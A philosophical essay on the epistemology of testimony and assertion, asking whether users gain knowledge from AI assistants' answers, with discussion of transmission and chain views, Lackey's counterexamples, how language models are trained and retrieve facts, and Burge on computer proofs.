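# The epistemology of testimony and the assertions of AI assistants

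## What testimony, warrant and assertion are, and how an assistant comes to state a fact

The epistemology of testimony is the philosophical study of how people come to know things from what others tell them. Suppose a user asks an AI assistant when the Forth Bridge, the old railway bridge outside Edinburgh, opened. The assistant answers "1890", and the user believes it and types the date into a worksheet for her class. She has seen no record of the opening and doesn't know how the assistant arrived at the year. What, if anything, makes her belief reasonable, and what should the assistant have done before it answered?

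Philosophers have long asked both questions about human speakers, the first mostly under the heading of testimony and the second under assertion. Assistants have given these questions new practical importance. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes language models, the programs behind assistants, as primary tools for finding information and as rivals to search engines on questions that call for synthesis. Calling the assistant a speaker and the user a hearer is a convenience that leaves open whether the assistant asserts anything.

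### Testimony, warrant and defeaters

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* uses "testimony" in the philosopher's sense, which covers any occasion on which one person tells another something and has no special connection with courtrooms. A friend who reports last night's score testifies, and so does a stranger who tells a traveller that the hotel is three blocks down the road.

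Some philosophers want a narrower definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* sets out an influential one by C. A. J. Coady. On his account, a speaker testifies only if the statement is evidence for the claim and the speaker offers it as evidence, the speaker has the competence or credentials to speak truly on the matter, and the hearer needs evidence on an open question. Critics object that people can testify without providing evidence. If someone you know to be hopeless on the subject tells you that people spontaneously combust all the time, he has surely testified, though his word is no evidence that they do. Jennifer Lackey distinguishes speaker testimony, in which the speaker reasonably intends to convey information, from hearer testimony, in which the hearer reasonably takes an act of communication to convey it, whatever the speaker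 meant. The assistant's answer about the bridge seems to fit the definition of hearer testimony even if the assistant intends nothing, provided that a program's output counts as an act of communication, which is open to doubt.

The user's belief about the bridge is true, but people can believe true things without knowing them. In *Warrant*, Alvin Plantinga describes a climber who has travelled two thousand miles to the North Cascades and, despite a forecast of sleet and snow, believes out of sheer optimism that the next day will be sunny. The climber turns out to be right, but didn't know that it would be sunny. Plantinga uses the word "warrant" for the property, whatever it is, that makes a true belief knowledge when the belief has enough of it.

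Plantinga holds that a belief has warrant when the believer's faculties are working properly, in the sort of environment that suits them, and according to a design that succeeds in aiming at truth. But suppose a person glances at a clock and correctly believes that it is 3:43, when the clock in fact stopped exactly twenty-four hours earlier. The person's eyes and the wider environment are fine, and only the clock is misleading, so Plantinga adds that the immediate surroundings must be favourable too. A similar problem arises for assistants, since a program might produce the right year for reasons that have little to do with the bridge.

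Warrant comes in degrees, so a hearer can have some of it without having enough for knowledge. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) applies this idea to advice from language models, but assigns warrant to the recommendation, relative to the decision at hand, rather than to the hearer. A recommendation has more warrant when it stays supported across a wider range of reasonable variations in the situation. Advice that loses its support when some small detail of the case changes has little warrant on this measure, even if it happens to be right.

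A defeater is a reason to doubt a statement or its source that takes away warrant the hearer would otherwise have. If you see a widget that looks blue and then learn that a blue light is shining on it, you lose your warrant for believing that it is blue. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology*, which uses this example, also retells a case about testimony from Gilbert Harman. Your friend Donald tells you that he is spending the summer in Italy, and you see him off at the airport. As a prank, he later has letters sent to you from San Francisco saying that he is there. If you read them, your belief that he is in Italy is still true but no longer warranted. If they are still unopened in a pile of mail, one can argue that you already lack knowledge because the evidence is so close to hand, even though your belief remains reasonable. A user with a contradictory web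 page one click away is in much the same position.

The user with the worksheet would have a plainer defeater if she discovered that the assistant had earlier mixed up the three large bridges that cross the Forth at that point. Philosophers disagree about whether she also needs positive reasons to trust the assistant, or may believe it as long as no defeater turns up.

### Judging the belief and judging the statement

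Sanford Goldberg describes a pair of cases, reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which Wilma has long known Fred to be reliable and he tells her that Barney has been at the stonecutters' conference all day. In the first case, Fred knows this, and Wilma comes to know it from him. In the second, Fred uncharacteristically makes the story up, but by luck Barney really was at the conference. Wilma hears the same words and has the same grounds for trusting them in both cases, but Goldberg concludes that she knows where Barney was only if Fred spoke from knowledge. Nobody would criticise Wilma in either case. Fred deserves criticism for inventing the story, and would deserve it even if Wilma had not believed him.

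So whether a hearer gains knowledge from a statement is a separate question from whether the speaker was right to make it. A speaker can also make a proper statement without giving the hearer knowledge. Lackey imagines Quinn, who is so infatuated with his friend Kevin that he believes whatever Kevin tells him. Kevin truthfully tells him that he is moving to Brooklyn. Kevin has done nothing wrong, yet Quinn arguably does not know that Kevin is moving, because he would have believed it despite massive evidence that Kevin was lying or joking.

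The two are easy to confuse because facts about the speaker bear on both. Fred's ignorance makes his statement improper, and on Goldberg's view it also prevents Wilma from knowing. (On the transmission view, a speaker's ignorance always does this, because a hearer can gain knowledge from testimony only if the speaker has it.) If the problem is the user's belief about the bridge, she needs more evidence or more caution. Her caution can't correct a problem with the assistant's statement, which requires someone to change how the assistant produces answers. Either problem can occur without the other, since a user may reasonably believe an assistant that guessed "1890", and a user who would believe anything may unreasonably believe an assistant that drew on an excellent record.

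### What a speaker needs before asserting

To assert something is to claim that it is so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* quotes C. S. Peirce's observation that one can affirm, deny, doubt or wish the same proposition. Someone who says that if it is raining there will be umbrella salesmen in the street has not asserted that it is raining. A norm of assertion is a rule about the standing a speaker must have toward a claim to assert it properly. Other rules also apply, so a statement can satisfy the norm of assertion and still be offensive or give away a secret.

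Four proposed norms of assertion dominate the debate. The knowledge norm, which Timothy Williamson put in its current form, permits a speaker to assert only what she knows. The truth norm permits her to assert only what is true. The justified-belief norm permits her to assert only what she believes on good grounds, even if it is false. The belief norm permits her to assert anything she believes.

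Williamson compares asserting something without knowing it to giving an order without the authority to do so. Part of his evidence is that people often challenge assertions by asking "How do you know?" Hardly anyone finds the question out of place, even when the speaker has said only that it is raining and nothing about her own knowledge. Peter Unger noticed that she also cannot escape the question by protesting that she never claimed to know, a point summarised in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms*. Benton, in *Knowledge is the Norm of Assertion*, imagines a speaker who states that it is raining, concedes when questioned that she does not know this, and then insists that it is raining. Her listener cannot make sense of this. Benton adds that "I don't know" is a perfectly good reply to someone who asks when a meeting starts, although the question was about the meeting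 and not about what anyone knows. A rule that speakers may assert only what they know would explain these observations.

The argument from the challenge "How do you know?" is weaker than it first appears. Graham (2023), in *Knowledge is Not Our Norm of Assertion*, points out that once a speaker has given excellent reasons, nobody grants them and then asks again how she knows. Perhaps the question is only a request for reasons. People also challenge assertions with "Are you sure?", and the same reasoning would show that speakers may assert only what is certain, which few philosophers accept.

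An honest speaker can also break the knowledge norm and the truth norm through bad luck. Suppose a friend asks whether you have any pets, and you answer that you have a cat at home, unaware that thieves have just taken it. Both norms count your answer as improper. Williamson replies that you spoke reasonably, so you usually escape criticism even though you broke the rule. Critics find this too convenient, since a norm that requires good grounds counts your answer as proper without a separate theory of excuses.

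In 2013 John Turri tested whether ordinary readers think an assertion must be true. In his story, Maria collects watches and keeps an inventory that she knows to be imperfect but extremely accurate. A guest asks whether she owns a 1990 Rolex Submariner, and she finds one listed in the inventory. Participants were asked whether she should tell the guest that she has one. Over 80 per cent of those who learned that the inventory was wrong about this watch said no, compared with 3 per cent of those who learned that it was right. These answers would strongly support a norm that assertions must be true if "should" referred only to what the rules require, but Graham explains that it can also refer to what would serve Maria's purposes. Marsili and Wiegmann repeated the study almost word for word, and 180 of 202 people answered no. They then asked the 180 why, giving half of them a choice between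 two explanations. Of that half, 64 per cent chose the explanation that Maria would fail in her intention to tell the truth without necessarily breaking a rule, and 35 per cent chose the one that she would also break a rule. When Kneer asked whether a speaker in a similar position was permitted to make the statement, a large majority said yes.

Current evidence suggests that people expect one another to have good grounds for what they assert, rather than knowledge. How good those grounds must be may depend on what is at stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a cook who half remembers making a curry for a vegan dinner a month ago. She may tell a guest who mildly dislikes cheese that the curry contains none, but she should not say this to a guest with a deadly allergy to lactose.

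Applying these norms to an assistant takes some care because the knowledge norm and both belief norms presuppose a speaker with beliefs, and some philosophers deny that language models have any. Lackey's version requires only that the claim be reasonable to believe, whether or not the speaker believes it, so it comes closest to something a designer could use. *The Polite Liar* (2025) goes further and evaluates a model's output without crediting the model with mental states. If a model with no access to tracking data outputs "Your package arrives Tuesday", the statement is unjustified, whatever happens inside the model. The example also raises the question of whether a speaker must check a claim before making it. None of the four norms covers this, and it is disputed even for human speakers.

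### From training text to an answer

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment. The training procedure then computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.7 if that probability was one half and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of words.

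Some of the training text concerns the Forth Bridge. A model predicts those passages better if it gives "1890" a high probability after "The Forth Bridge opened in", so training adjusts the parameters to encode the date. Marchal and colleagues call what a model stores in this way parametric knowledge, and note that questions can draw it out. Pretraining therefore exposes the model to a large number of sources, but the penalty measures only how well its predictions fit the text, not whether they are true of the bridge. A passage with the wrong year affects the parameters in the same way as a passage with the right one, so when the model learns the right year, it is because more of the text agrees on it.

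Next, developers train the model on sample answers, and then on ratings. The model generates several answers to a question, people or other models rate them, and the procedure adjusts the parameters to make highly rated answers more likely. Whether a source comes into this depends on the rater. One who looks up the bridge brings in a record, while one who rewards a clear and confident tone brings in only a preference. For this reason Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, predicts that ratings based on preference will improve a model's conversational manner before they improve what he calls answerability, the extent to which a mismatch with the facts can affect what the system produces or accepts. (In mathematics and programming, developers can also reward answers that pass an automatic test, which ties training to something firmer than taste.)

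When the user asks her question, the assistant may answer by recall from training. The model computes probabilities from her words and its fixed parameters and produces an answer piece by piece, without consulting any document. Its only contact with sources was during training. If historians corrected the date tomorrow, the answer could not reflect the correction until someone retrained the model or gave it the new information. Reynolds calls such a system's remaining link to the facts derivative. The link can be good if the original writers were careful and training preserved the results of their care. But recall lacks provenance, a record of where the claim came from, because the parameters blend the effects of countless passages and do not show which ones supplied the date. If the user asks "How do you know?", the model composes its reply in the same way as it composed the date.

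With retrieval, the assistant instead sends a query to a search engine or database, places the text of the documents it finds alongside the user's question, and generates an answer from both. Because it consults a source while answering, it can pick up a recent correction and show the user which page it used. It is still relying on a document rather than observing the bridge, and the page may be wrong or the model may garble it.

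Reynolds illustrates the difference with a laboratory report that a sample contains 3.2 mg of lead. If the sentence comes from a calibrated instrument backed by logs and reference standards, there are many ways to detect an error. If a model working from text alone produces the same sentence because such numbers are usual in these reports, there are very few. The user with the worksheet cannot tell which kind of answer "1890" is unless the assistant shows her where it looked.

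## The teacher who does not believe her lesson: must a speaker know what she passes on?

Goldberg holds that Wilma learns where Barney was only if Fred knew it. This fits a picture of testimony that most people find natural, in which speakers pass their knowledge to hearers and so cannot pass on knowledge they lack. If this picture is right, the user who asked about the Forth Bridge may have a true and reasonable belief that still falls short of knowledge, because it is doubtful that an assistant knows anything.

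### Two claims about passing knowledge on

Defenders of the transmission view usually make two claims, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states separately. The necessity claim is that a hearer knows something on the basis of a speaker's testimony only if the speaker knows it too. The sufficiency claim is that a hearer comes to know something if the speaker knows it and the hearer believes it on the speaker's word and has no undefeated defeater.

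In *Counterexamples to Testimonial Transmission* (2019), Graham and Bachman compare the hearer to someone who has run up a bar bill and has no money, and whose friend can settle it only if the friend has cash. They list Angus Ross, Michael Welbourne and Robert Audi among the defenders of the necessity claim, and C. A. J. Coady and Gareth Evans among the defenders of the sufficiency claim. Timothy Williamson accepts both for normal circumstances. To refute the necessity claim, a critic needs a case in which a hearer learns from an ignorant speaker. Refuting the sufficiency claim requires a case in which a hearer without defeaters fails to learn from a knowledgeable speaker.

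Part of the view's appeal comes from a comparison with memory. You can't come to know something just by remembering it if you never knew it before, and supposedly you can't come to know it from me if I don't know it myself. Lackey (1999), in *Testimonial knowledge and transmission*, accepted the claim about memory but rejected the one about testimony. She later argued that memory can produce new knowledge too, so anyone who relies on the comparison now has to defend both claims.

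Horvath (2008), in *Testimony, Transmission, and Safety*, gives a better reason to take the view seriously, which is that talk can spread knowledge only if somebody has first found it out. He imagines a country whose inhabitants are all blind and tell one another practically everything they know. However long they talk, none of them will learn that blood is red, because no visual information enters the conversation.

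### A teacher, a patient and a devoted friend

Lackey uses her best-known case to attack the necessity claim. Stella, a fourth-grade teacher, has been a creationist since she was very young. She admits that the scientific evidence is overwhelmingly against her and that she believes on faith. But she thinks a teacher should present whatever the evidence best supports, so she prepares notes from reliable books and tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. The children believe her. Stella does not know what she taught them, because knowing something requires believing it, but the children now seem to know it.

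It matters that Stella vouches for the lesson. Carter and Nickel, in *On Testimony and Transmission* (2014), contrast her with Ian, an eight-year-old whose father has laryngitis and cannot phone the internet company. Ian makes the call and repeats the instructions without understanding them, and his father repairs the connection. A defender of the transmission view can reply that Ian did not testify but only passed words along, like a voice-message machine. That reply does not work for Stella, who understands what she teaches and explains it as an expert. An assistant resembles each of them in part. It may have no more of a view about evolution than Ian has about routers, but it composes its own sentences and can answer follow-up questions.

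The persistent believer is a different kind of case against the necessity claim. A neurosurgeon tells Millicent, falsely, that implants are disrupting her vision. She accepts this but goes on believing what she sees. She is then the only person to see a badger in a field, and she later tells her friend Bradley about it. Her eyes were working, but she has a powerful reason to distrust them, and this defeater deprives her of knowledge. Bradley doesn't know about the surgeon's warning and has good reason to trust Millicent, so he seems to know about the badger although she does not.

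Yu (2026), in *Testimonial Knowledge without Speaker Knowledge*, finds this the clearest of Lackey's challenges because Bradley does not share the problem with Millicent's position. The surgeon spoke privately to Millicent, whereas the unopened letters from San Francisco were lying in your own pile of mail. This difference answers the objection that the surgeon's warning, like the letters, is a defeater that the hearer was merely lucky to miss. If warnings as remote as the surgeon's counted against a hearer, few people would learn anything from anyone.

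Lackey uses a compulsively trusting hearer as a counterexample to the sufficiency claim. Quinn is infatuated with Kevin and would have believed him about his move to Brooklyn whatever the evidence. Kevin knows that he is moving and Quinn has no defeater, but Lackey denies that Quinn comes to know it. Graham and Bachman doubt that the case seriously threatens the sufficiency claim, since its defenders never meant it to cover hearers who are prone to irrationality and could add an exception for them.

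In *Testimonial Knowledge*, Graham (2016) gives a case that is harder to accommodate because the hearer does nothing wrong. A father visits his sick mother in hospital and tells her that her grandson is well, which he knows to be true. But the boy has serious health problems, and if he were ill or even dead, his father would say the same thing to spare her. The grandmother believes a truth she heard from someone who knows it, but she does not come to know it herself, because she would have heard the same words in any case. So the sufficiency claim is false unless its defenders add a condition about what the speaker would have said otherwise. If they do, a critic will ask whether that condition alone explains the hearer's knowledge, with the speaker's knowledge contributing nothing.

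### The people who wrote the textbooks

In *Can Testimony Generate Knowledge?*, Graham (2006) rejects the necessity claim but denies that Stella's case refutes the idea behind it. The scientists and authors she relied on knew that humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, and their knowledge reached the children through her even though she lacked it. Paul Faulkner makes the same point and concludes that the necessity claim was badly worded.

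The better wording is the chain view, which requires someone earlier in the chain of speakers to have known, but not the last speaker. Michael Dummett requires the first speaker to have known, and his version is usually stated as also requiring that she did not learn it by being told. Faulkner requires only that some earlier speaker knew. The chain view suits assistants much better than the transmission view does. If the date the user is given, "1890", goes back to people who recorded the opening of the bridge, she can owe her knowledge to them even if the assistant knows nothing.

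Lackey rejects this defence. Suppose that whoever wrote Stella's textbook was also a creationist, and just as conscientious. It would be odd to say that the children learn from the book if its writer believed it but learn nothing if she didn't, when every sentence in it is the same. On Lackey's account, the children know because Stella's statements are reliable, whether or not some distant writer had knowledge to pass on. The children know on both this account and the chain view, so Stella's case cannot decide between them. That would take a case in which a hearer learns something that nobody in the chain knew.

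Millicent's badger is arguably such a case already, since nobody else saw it. But the case depends on the claim that a misleading defeater destroys her knowledge. Carter and Nickel look for cases that depend on the speaker's lack of belief instead.

### Chains in which nobody knows

Carter and Nickel start from a case of Graham's in which Mr Jones, a creationist teacher with a deep understanding of fossils, finds one on a field trip. He correctly works out that an extinct creature lived on that spot millions of years ago, and tells his pupils so without believing it. Nobody knew this before, so if the pupils now know it, they are the first. Jones is not a practising scientist, and Carter and Nickel worry that a critic could question his methods. They replace him with Bella, a creationist researcher who finds fossils that prove, by scientific standards, that modern humans evolved from *Homo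 erectus*. She writes a report and shows it only to Stella, who teaches the result, although neither woman believes it.

Carter and Nickel then raise three objections to their own case. First, any introductory biology book makes the same claim about human evolution, so Stella has knowledgeable sources besides Bella. Second, Audi objects that if the children rely on Stella's word alone, they do not know, because she would teach whatever the school required, true or false. If they also have reason to think that the school requires only truths, their knowledge does not come purely from testimony. Third, Sebastian Kletzl objects that Stella is really reporting what the experts say, as a lecturer on Plato may state Plato's opinions without adding "according to Plato" each time. On this reading she speaks from knowledge, because she knows what the experts say.

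In the repaired case, a scientific theory predicts a particle that nobody has observed. Observing it would be compelling evidence against a certain religious doctrine. Three brilliant physicists who accept the doctrine receive large, unconditional grants, and each expects to show that the particle does not appear. One of them observes it and submits the result to *Nature*. The journal sends the paper to the other two, who repeat the experiment and confirm the result. *Nature* publishes the paper, and Stella teaches the result in an elective physics course. Stella and the three physicists all still accept the doctrine and do not believe that the particle exists.

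Each change answers an objection. The result is new, so no textbook could have supplied it independently. The course is elective and Stella chose the topic, so she is not simply teaching whatever the school demands. Carter and Nickel add that Audi's dilemma proves too much, since pupils generally assume that teachers teach truths, and if that disqualified them, almost nobody would learn by testimony in a classroom. Against Kletzl, they argue that students in a science class take their teacher to be talking about the world, and that Stella does nothing to correct them. They also argue that "according to the physicist, the particle exists" would be false, because the physicist doesn't think so. This second argument is weak, because Kletzl needs only that the physicist asserted it, and she did, in print. But the first argument is enough, since the students come to believe that there is such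 a particle, not merely that someone reported one.

In cases of this kind, a speaker has information that could count as evidence for a claim, and she states the claim to suitable hearers in a setting that suggests expertise, such as a laboratory or a court. She doesn't believe the claim because her private standards of evidence differ from those of the setting. Carter and Nickel construct another such case from a variation on *The Brothers Karamazov* in which Dmitri did kill his father. His fiancée can see that the court will conclude that the evidence suggests he is guilty, so she testifies to this, though she does not accept it herself.

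The particle case succeeds against the chain view as Dummett and Faulkner state it. If the students know, they know something that no earlier speaker knew, and it is hard to deny that they know without also denying that people learn physics from properly refereed journals. The case has less force against a chain view with a looser requirement. The physicists made the observation, understood it and checked it, so they had everything knowledge requires except belief. Tyler Burge, who once defended a chain requirement as part of his account of how testimony preserves content, now holds that the students' knowledge resides in the chain collectively, even if no individual has all of it. Carter and Nickel suspect that this is dogmatic and ask for an independent reason to insist that knowledge must already be present somewhere. The country of the blind supplies at least part of one, because its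 speakers lack any contact with colour and their hearers can't make up for it.

Horvath had already suggested that nobody can learn something through testimony unless someone in the chain had access to a reliable source on the matter other than testimony. That person need not know what she passes on. His example is René, a philosopher who believes that an evil demon feeds him illusions of an external world. René stands at a high wall and describes the football match on the other side to John, who is too short to see it. René believes none of his own commentary, but his eyesight is excellent and John learns every detail of his team's defeat. According to Horvath, this is acceptable because René had access to a reliable source. The physicists and Millicent also meet this condition, but the blind talkers do not.

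Horvath then tries to refute his own principle by appealing to the idea that knowledge must be safe, meaning that the knower could not easily have been wrong. He splits this into two conditions. First, the belief must be true in every situation close to the actual one where you form it in the same way. Second, any different belief you might easily have formed in that way must also be true. Graham illustrates the need for the second condition with someone who concludes that 14 + 27 = 41 by flipping a coin. The sum could not have been false, so the belief meets the first condition. It fails the second because the coin might easily have led him to a wrong answer.

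In Horvath's case, Peter is a perfect informant who tells people only truths. A cosmic event that occurs only once in the universe's history makes him say, in his friend Thomas's living room, that sound waves with frequencies between 20 Hz and 20 kHz occur. Thomas believes him. Peter had no source for this, but speaking produces such sound waves, so the sentence is true whenever anyone says it aloud. The event also could not easily have made Peter say something false, because it is too rare to happen in any other way. Both facts make Thomas's belief safe. Horvath concludes that we must give up either his principle about sources or the safety account of knowledge, and he gives up the principle.

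This is less convincing than the particle case. Peter's perfect record does not explain why Thomas is right, since the event bypassed whatever makes Peter careful. Some safety theorists also require that a true belief be due to a cognitive ability, and it is hard to see whose ability that would be here. Horvath tests his case against added requirements of justification and good evidence, but not against this one. So the case shows that his principle conflicts with a pure safety account, and a reader who finds it absurd that Thomas has learned any acoustics can reasonably conclude that the account is at fault. Horvath himself thinks the principle holds in almost every real instance of testimonial knowledge.

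### Reliable statements

Lackey's rival account does not depend on the speaker's state of mind at all. Zimmerman (2008), reviewing *Learning from Words*, says that a person's reliability as a speaker matters, not her reliability as a believer. A statement is reliable in this sense if the speaker would not easily have made it if it were false.

Lackey separates the two kinds of reliability with Bertha, who compulsively lies about the animals she sees. A surgeon cannot cure her, so he secretly creates a second lesion that makes her misidentify them just as consistently. When she sees a deer, she takes it for a horse and, meaning to lie, says she saw a deer. Her statements about wild animals are therefore nearly always true, although her beliefs about them are nearly always false. Lackey holds that someone who trusts Bertha's report of a deer learns that there is a deer. The father in the hospital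 is the opposite case, because his belief is true and well founded but his statement is worthless as a guide. Lackey's account also covers Stella, Millicent and the physicists, since it does not require that anyone behind their statements had the knowledge. It is the most developed form of the generation view, on which testimony can give a hearer knowledge that no speaker in the chain had.

A reliable statement does not always give the hearer knowledge, however. Pierre, newly arrived in Chicago, asks the nearest passer-by, Zoe, for directions to the Sears Tower. Zoe knows the way and would never mislead him, but everyone else in that part of the city is incompetent or a liar. Lackey denies that Pierre knows where the tower is, because he could easily have asked one of them, and she adds a condition about the hearer's surroundings. Graham takes the case to show that safety is a property of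 the hearer's belief. On this view, a hearer knows if she could not easily have gone wrong by believing as she did, and a reliable statement usually ensures this. Someone who picks an assistant at random from an app store full of bad ones might therefore not know what it tells her, even if it is reliable.

Defenders of the transmission view reply to many of these cases that a hearer can learn from an ignorant speaker by treating what she says as a sign, as one might learn to predict the weather from the behaviour of animals. They say the hearer gains knowledge this way, but not testimonial knowledge, because he draws on what he already knows about the speaker's track record. Graham and Bachman answer with a thought experiment. They imagine a child who simply believes a teacher who knows her subject, and an exact psychological duplicate of that child in Mr Jones's class. The duplicate trusts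 Jones just as the first child trusts her teacher, rather than studying him for signs, and Jones's private thoughts cannot change what is going on in her mind.

This answer seems right. The defender could still reserve the term "testimonial knowledge" for knowledge that some speaker had, but that would settle only what to call the children's knowledge.

### Three answers from an assistant

These views have different implications when the speaker is an AI assistant. First, suppose the assistant repeats a textbook fact, such as that the Forth Bridge opened in 1890. Next, suppose it combines two known facts that nobody has put together before. A company history records that a certain foreman spent all of March 1887 in Lisbon, and a museum catalogue records that whoever signed a particular order for steel did so in person in Edinburgh on 12 March that year. The assistant tells the user that the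 foreman did not sign the order. Finally, suppose the user asks on which weekday a certain labourer first reported for work. The assistant has no relevant information but answers "Tuesday", which happens to be correct. In each case the user believes the answer and has no defeater.

| Does the user know? | Repeats a textbook fact | Draws a new conclusion from two known facts | States a truth by luck |
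|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission view | Only if the assistant knows it | Only if the assistant knows it | No |
| Chain view | Yes, if the answer comes from someone who knew | No | No |
| Chain view with collective knowledge | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, if the assistant combines the facts soundly | No |
| Reliable-statement account | Yes, if it would not easily have given a wrong date | Yes, if it would not easily have drawn a false conclusion | No |

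The transmission view gives the harshest results. If assistants have no beliefs, they know nothing, and nobody has ever gained testimonial knowledge from one, even about the date of a famous bridge. A defender can soften this by treating the assistant as another Ian, who carries a message from the textbook's author, but that is the chain view. A defender can also allow that the user knows the date as one knows the weather from how animals behave. This fits a user who has some idea of how often the assistant is right, but many users have never thought about it.

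The chain view requires that the assistant's answer come from someone who knew the date, not just that someone knew it. This is easy to establish for Stella, who could name her library books, and much harder for an answer recalled from training, which comes with no record of its sources. The requirement also explains the verdict on "Tuesday". The labourer's employer presumably knew the day, but that knowledge played no part in producing the answer.

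The case of the foreman divides the views most sharply. One writer knew that the foreman was in Lisbon and another knew about the order, but nobody knew that he hadn't signed it, so on the ordinary chain view the user doesn't know it either. That is hard to believe, because if a human archivist had drawn the same conclusion and told her, she would have learned it, even if the archivist was a sceptic like René who believed nothing in his own archive. Burge's collective version gives the better result, since all the supporting knowledge is in the chain, but only by counting the assistant's inference as part of the chain's contribution. The user's knowledge then depends on whether the assistant makes such inferences reliably, which brings the collective version most of the way to Lackey's account.

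"Tuesday" is the only answer on which all the views agree. The user does not gain knowledge from it, because the assistant could just as easily have said "Thursday" and the user would have believed that too. Graham's coin-flipper shows that the same holds for necessary truths, so a user does not gain knowledge of a sum from an assistant that gets it right by chance. If Horvath is right, there is an odd exception for sentences that guarantee their own truth, such as "sound waves occur" spoken aloud by a malfunctioning voice assistant.

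The reliable-statement account gives the most sensible results across the table, but it doesn't settle which range of questions a speaker must be reliable about. If the assistant gives the date 1890 for all three Forth bridges, a user who asks about the railway bridge gets a true belief. Whether that belief is knowledge depends on how we describe her way of forming it. She could easily have gone wrong by "asking this assistant about Forth bridges", but not by "asking this assistant about the railway bridge". Fred Dretske raised a similar problem with George, who can always tell when he is drinking a Médoc and knows that it is a Bordeaux, but who also believes that Chianti comes from Bordeaux. Dretske concluded that a friend cannot learn from George that he drank a Bordeaux last night, even when George knows that he did, because George would have said the same after drinking Chianti. Horvath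 argues that we must divide ways of forming beliefs fairly finely, or even eyesight would count as unreliable because people sometimes look at things in bad light. He admits that he has no exact rule for how finely to divide them. Without one, whether an assistant's statement is reliable depends partly on which neighbouring questions we choose to count.

### Counter-closure

Baggio, in *Counter-Closure Principles in the Age of Complex Software Systems* (2025), connects the necessity claim to a wider family of counter-closure principles and asks whether they rule out learning from AI. Under a closure principle, knowledge extends from premises to what one competently deduces from them. Under a counter-closure principle, if you know a conclusion solely because you inferred it from a premise, you must have known the premise. The version for testimony is the necessity claim. Baggio adds a third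 version for understanding, on which a hearer can come to understand something solely through a speaker's testimony only if the speaker understands it. All three express the idea that one cannot get from a source an epistemic good that the source lacks.

The version for inference has a well-known counterexample from Ted Warfield. A man with a meeting at seven looks at his accurate watch, reads 2:58, and infers that he is not late. The time is actually 2:57, so his premise is false and he does not know it, but surely he knows that he isn't late. Baggio contrasts him with someone who infers that a classmate owns a Ford from the false premise that Nogot owns one, when the real owner is another classmate, Havit. If the man with the watch discovered his error, he could fall back on the premise that it is about 2:58, but the other thinker has no such premise and so doesn't know that a classmate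 owns a Ford.

This contrast bears on another defence of the transmission view. Elizabeth Fricker and Faulkner argue that anyone who takes a speaker's word believes, among other things, that the speaker knows, and that if this belief is false, it undermines any belief that rests on it. By Baggio's test, the false belief need not have this effect. A user who thinks "the assistant knows when the bridge opened" may be wrong about the assistant. If she found this out and could fall back on "the assistant is nearly always right about things like this", she would be in the same position as the man with the watch.

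In discussing testimony, Baggio compares Stella's case with two others. Lilith, a teacher borrowed from Federica Malfatti, denies that humans are warming the climate but conscientiously teaches her students the scientific account. HealthBot-X is an imaginary medical AI with no beliefs. A patient's partner enters five years of symptoms, scans and history, and the program suggests a rare neurological disorder that every specialist had missed and recommends an antibody test. Baggio argues that the cases have the same structure because in each, a source draws competently on reliable material and a hearer gains knowledge or understanding that the source lacks. Someone who accepts this for Stella and Lilith should also accept it for HealthBot-X. He concludes that the counter-closure principles for testimony and understanding face serious problems and give no good reason to deny that AI can be a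 source of either.

The parallel is persuasive against the strict transmission view, which Baggio says is his target, rather than the weaker chain view. HealthBot-X is not his best evidence, though. The doctors review the program's reasoning and confirm the diagnosis, and it is doubtful that they knew what was wrong with their patient before the antibody test came back. Until then, the program had given them an excellent hypothesis. Baggio replies that understanding comes in degrees and that the program supplied the first degree. That may be true of understanding, but it does not show that the doctors knew the diagnosis on the program's word alone.

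AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is a stronger example. Biologists knew the physical principles of protein folding but could not in practice use them to work out the structures the program predicted. Baggio calls such a system an originator of knowledge, not a mere intermediary. If he is right, AlphaFold is a problem for the chain view too, because no human in the chain knew the structures, and the program's step from data to prediction is far larger than the one about the foreman. A defender of the chain view can reply that a biologist who accepts a predicted structure because she knows how well earlier predictions have held up seems to be reading an instrument rather than taking anybody's word.

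## The computer-printed proof: is a machine's answer testimony or an instrument reading?

Long before AlphaFold, mathematicians had to decide whether to treat a computer's output as an instrument reading or as testimony. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Their proof relied on a computer to check well over a thousand configurations, too many to work through comfortably by hand. Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that mathematicians therefore accepted the theorem partly on empirical grounds, much as physicists accept the result of an experiment. Tyler Burge disagreed in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998), arguing that someone who reads a computer's printout can have a right to believe it without first gathering evidence about the machine.

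### A default right to believe

The argument starts from a principle Burge had defended in *Content Preservation* (1993): a person is entitled to accept something that is presented to her as true and that she finds intelligible, unless she has stronger reasons not to. An entitlement, in Burge's sense, is a warrant that someone can have without being able to state or defend it, so even a child can have one.

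Burge argues that an intelligible message normally has a rational source, because sentences get their content from beings who reason. A rational source is a guide to truth, other things being equal, because one function of reason is to find and present truths. Rational people do lie, but Burge thinks that lying, unlike telling the truth, needs a special explanation, such as something the speaker stands to gain.

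Burge also denies that the hearer's grounds must include seeing or hearing the words. Someone who works through a long proof relies on memory to keep the earlier lines available, but she does not add "my memory is reliable" to the premises. Similarly, Burge says, sight can give a reader the content of a message without becoming evidence for it. She could therefore know a theorem a priori, that is, without using sense experience as evidence, even though she read it on a sheet of paper.

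A machine's printout needs rational backing, but this can come from the people who designed and programmed the machine, so the machine doesn't have to think. The reader may presume that the backing exists until she learns of a problem such as a hardware fault.

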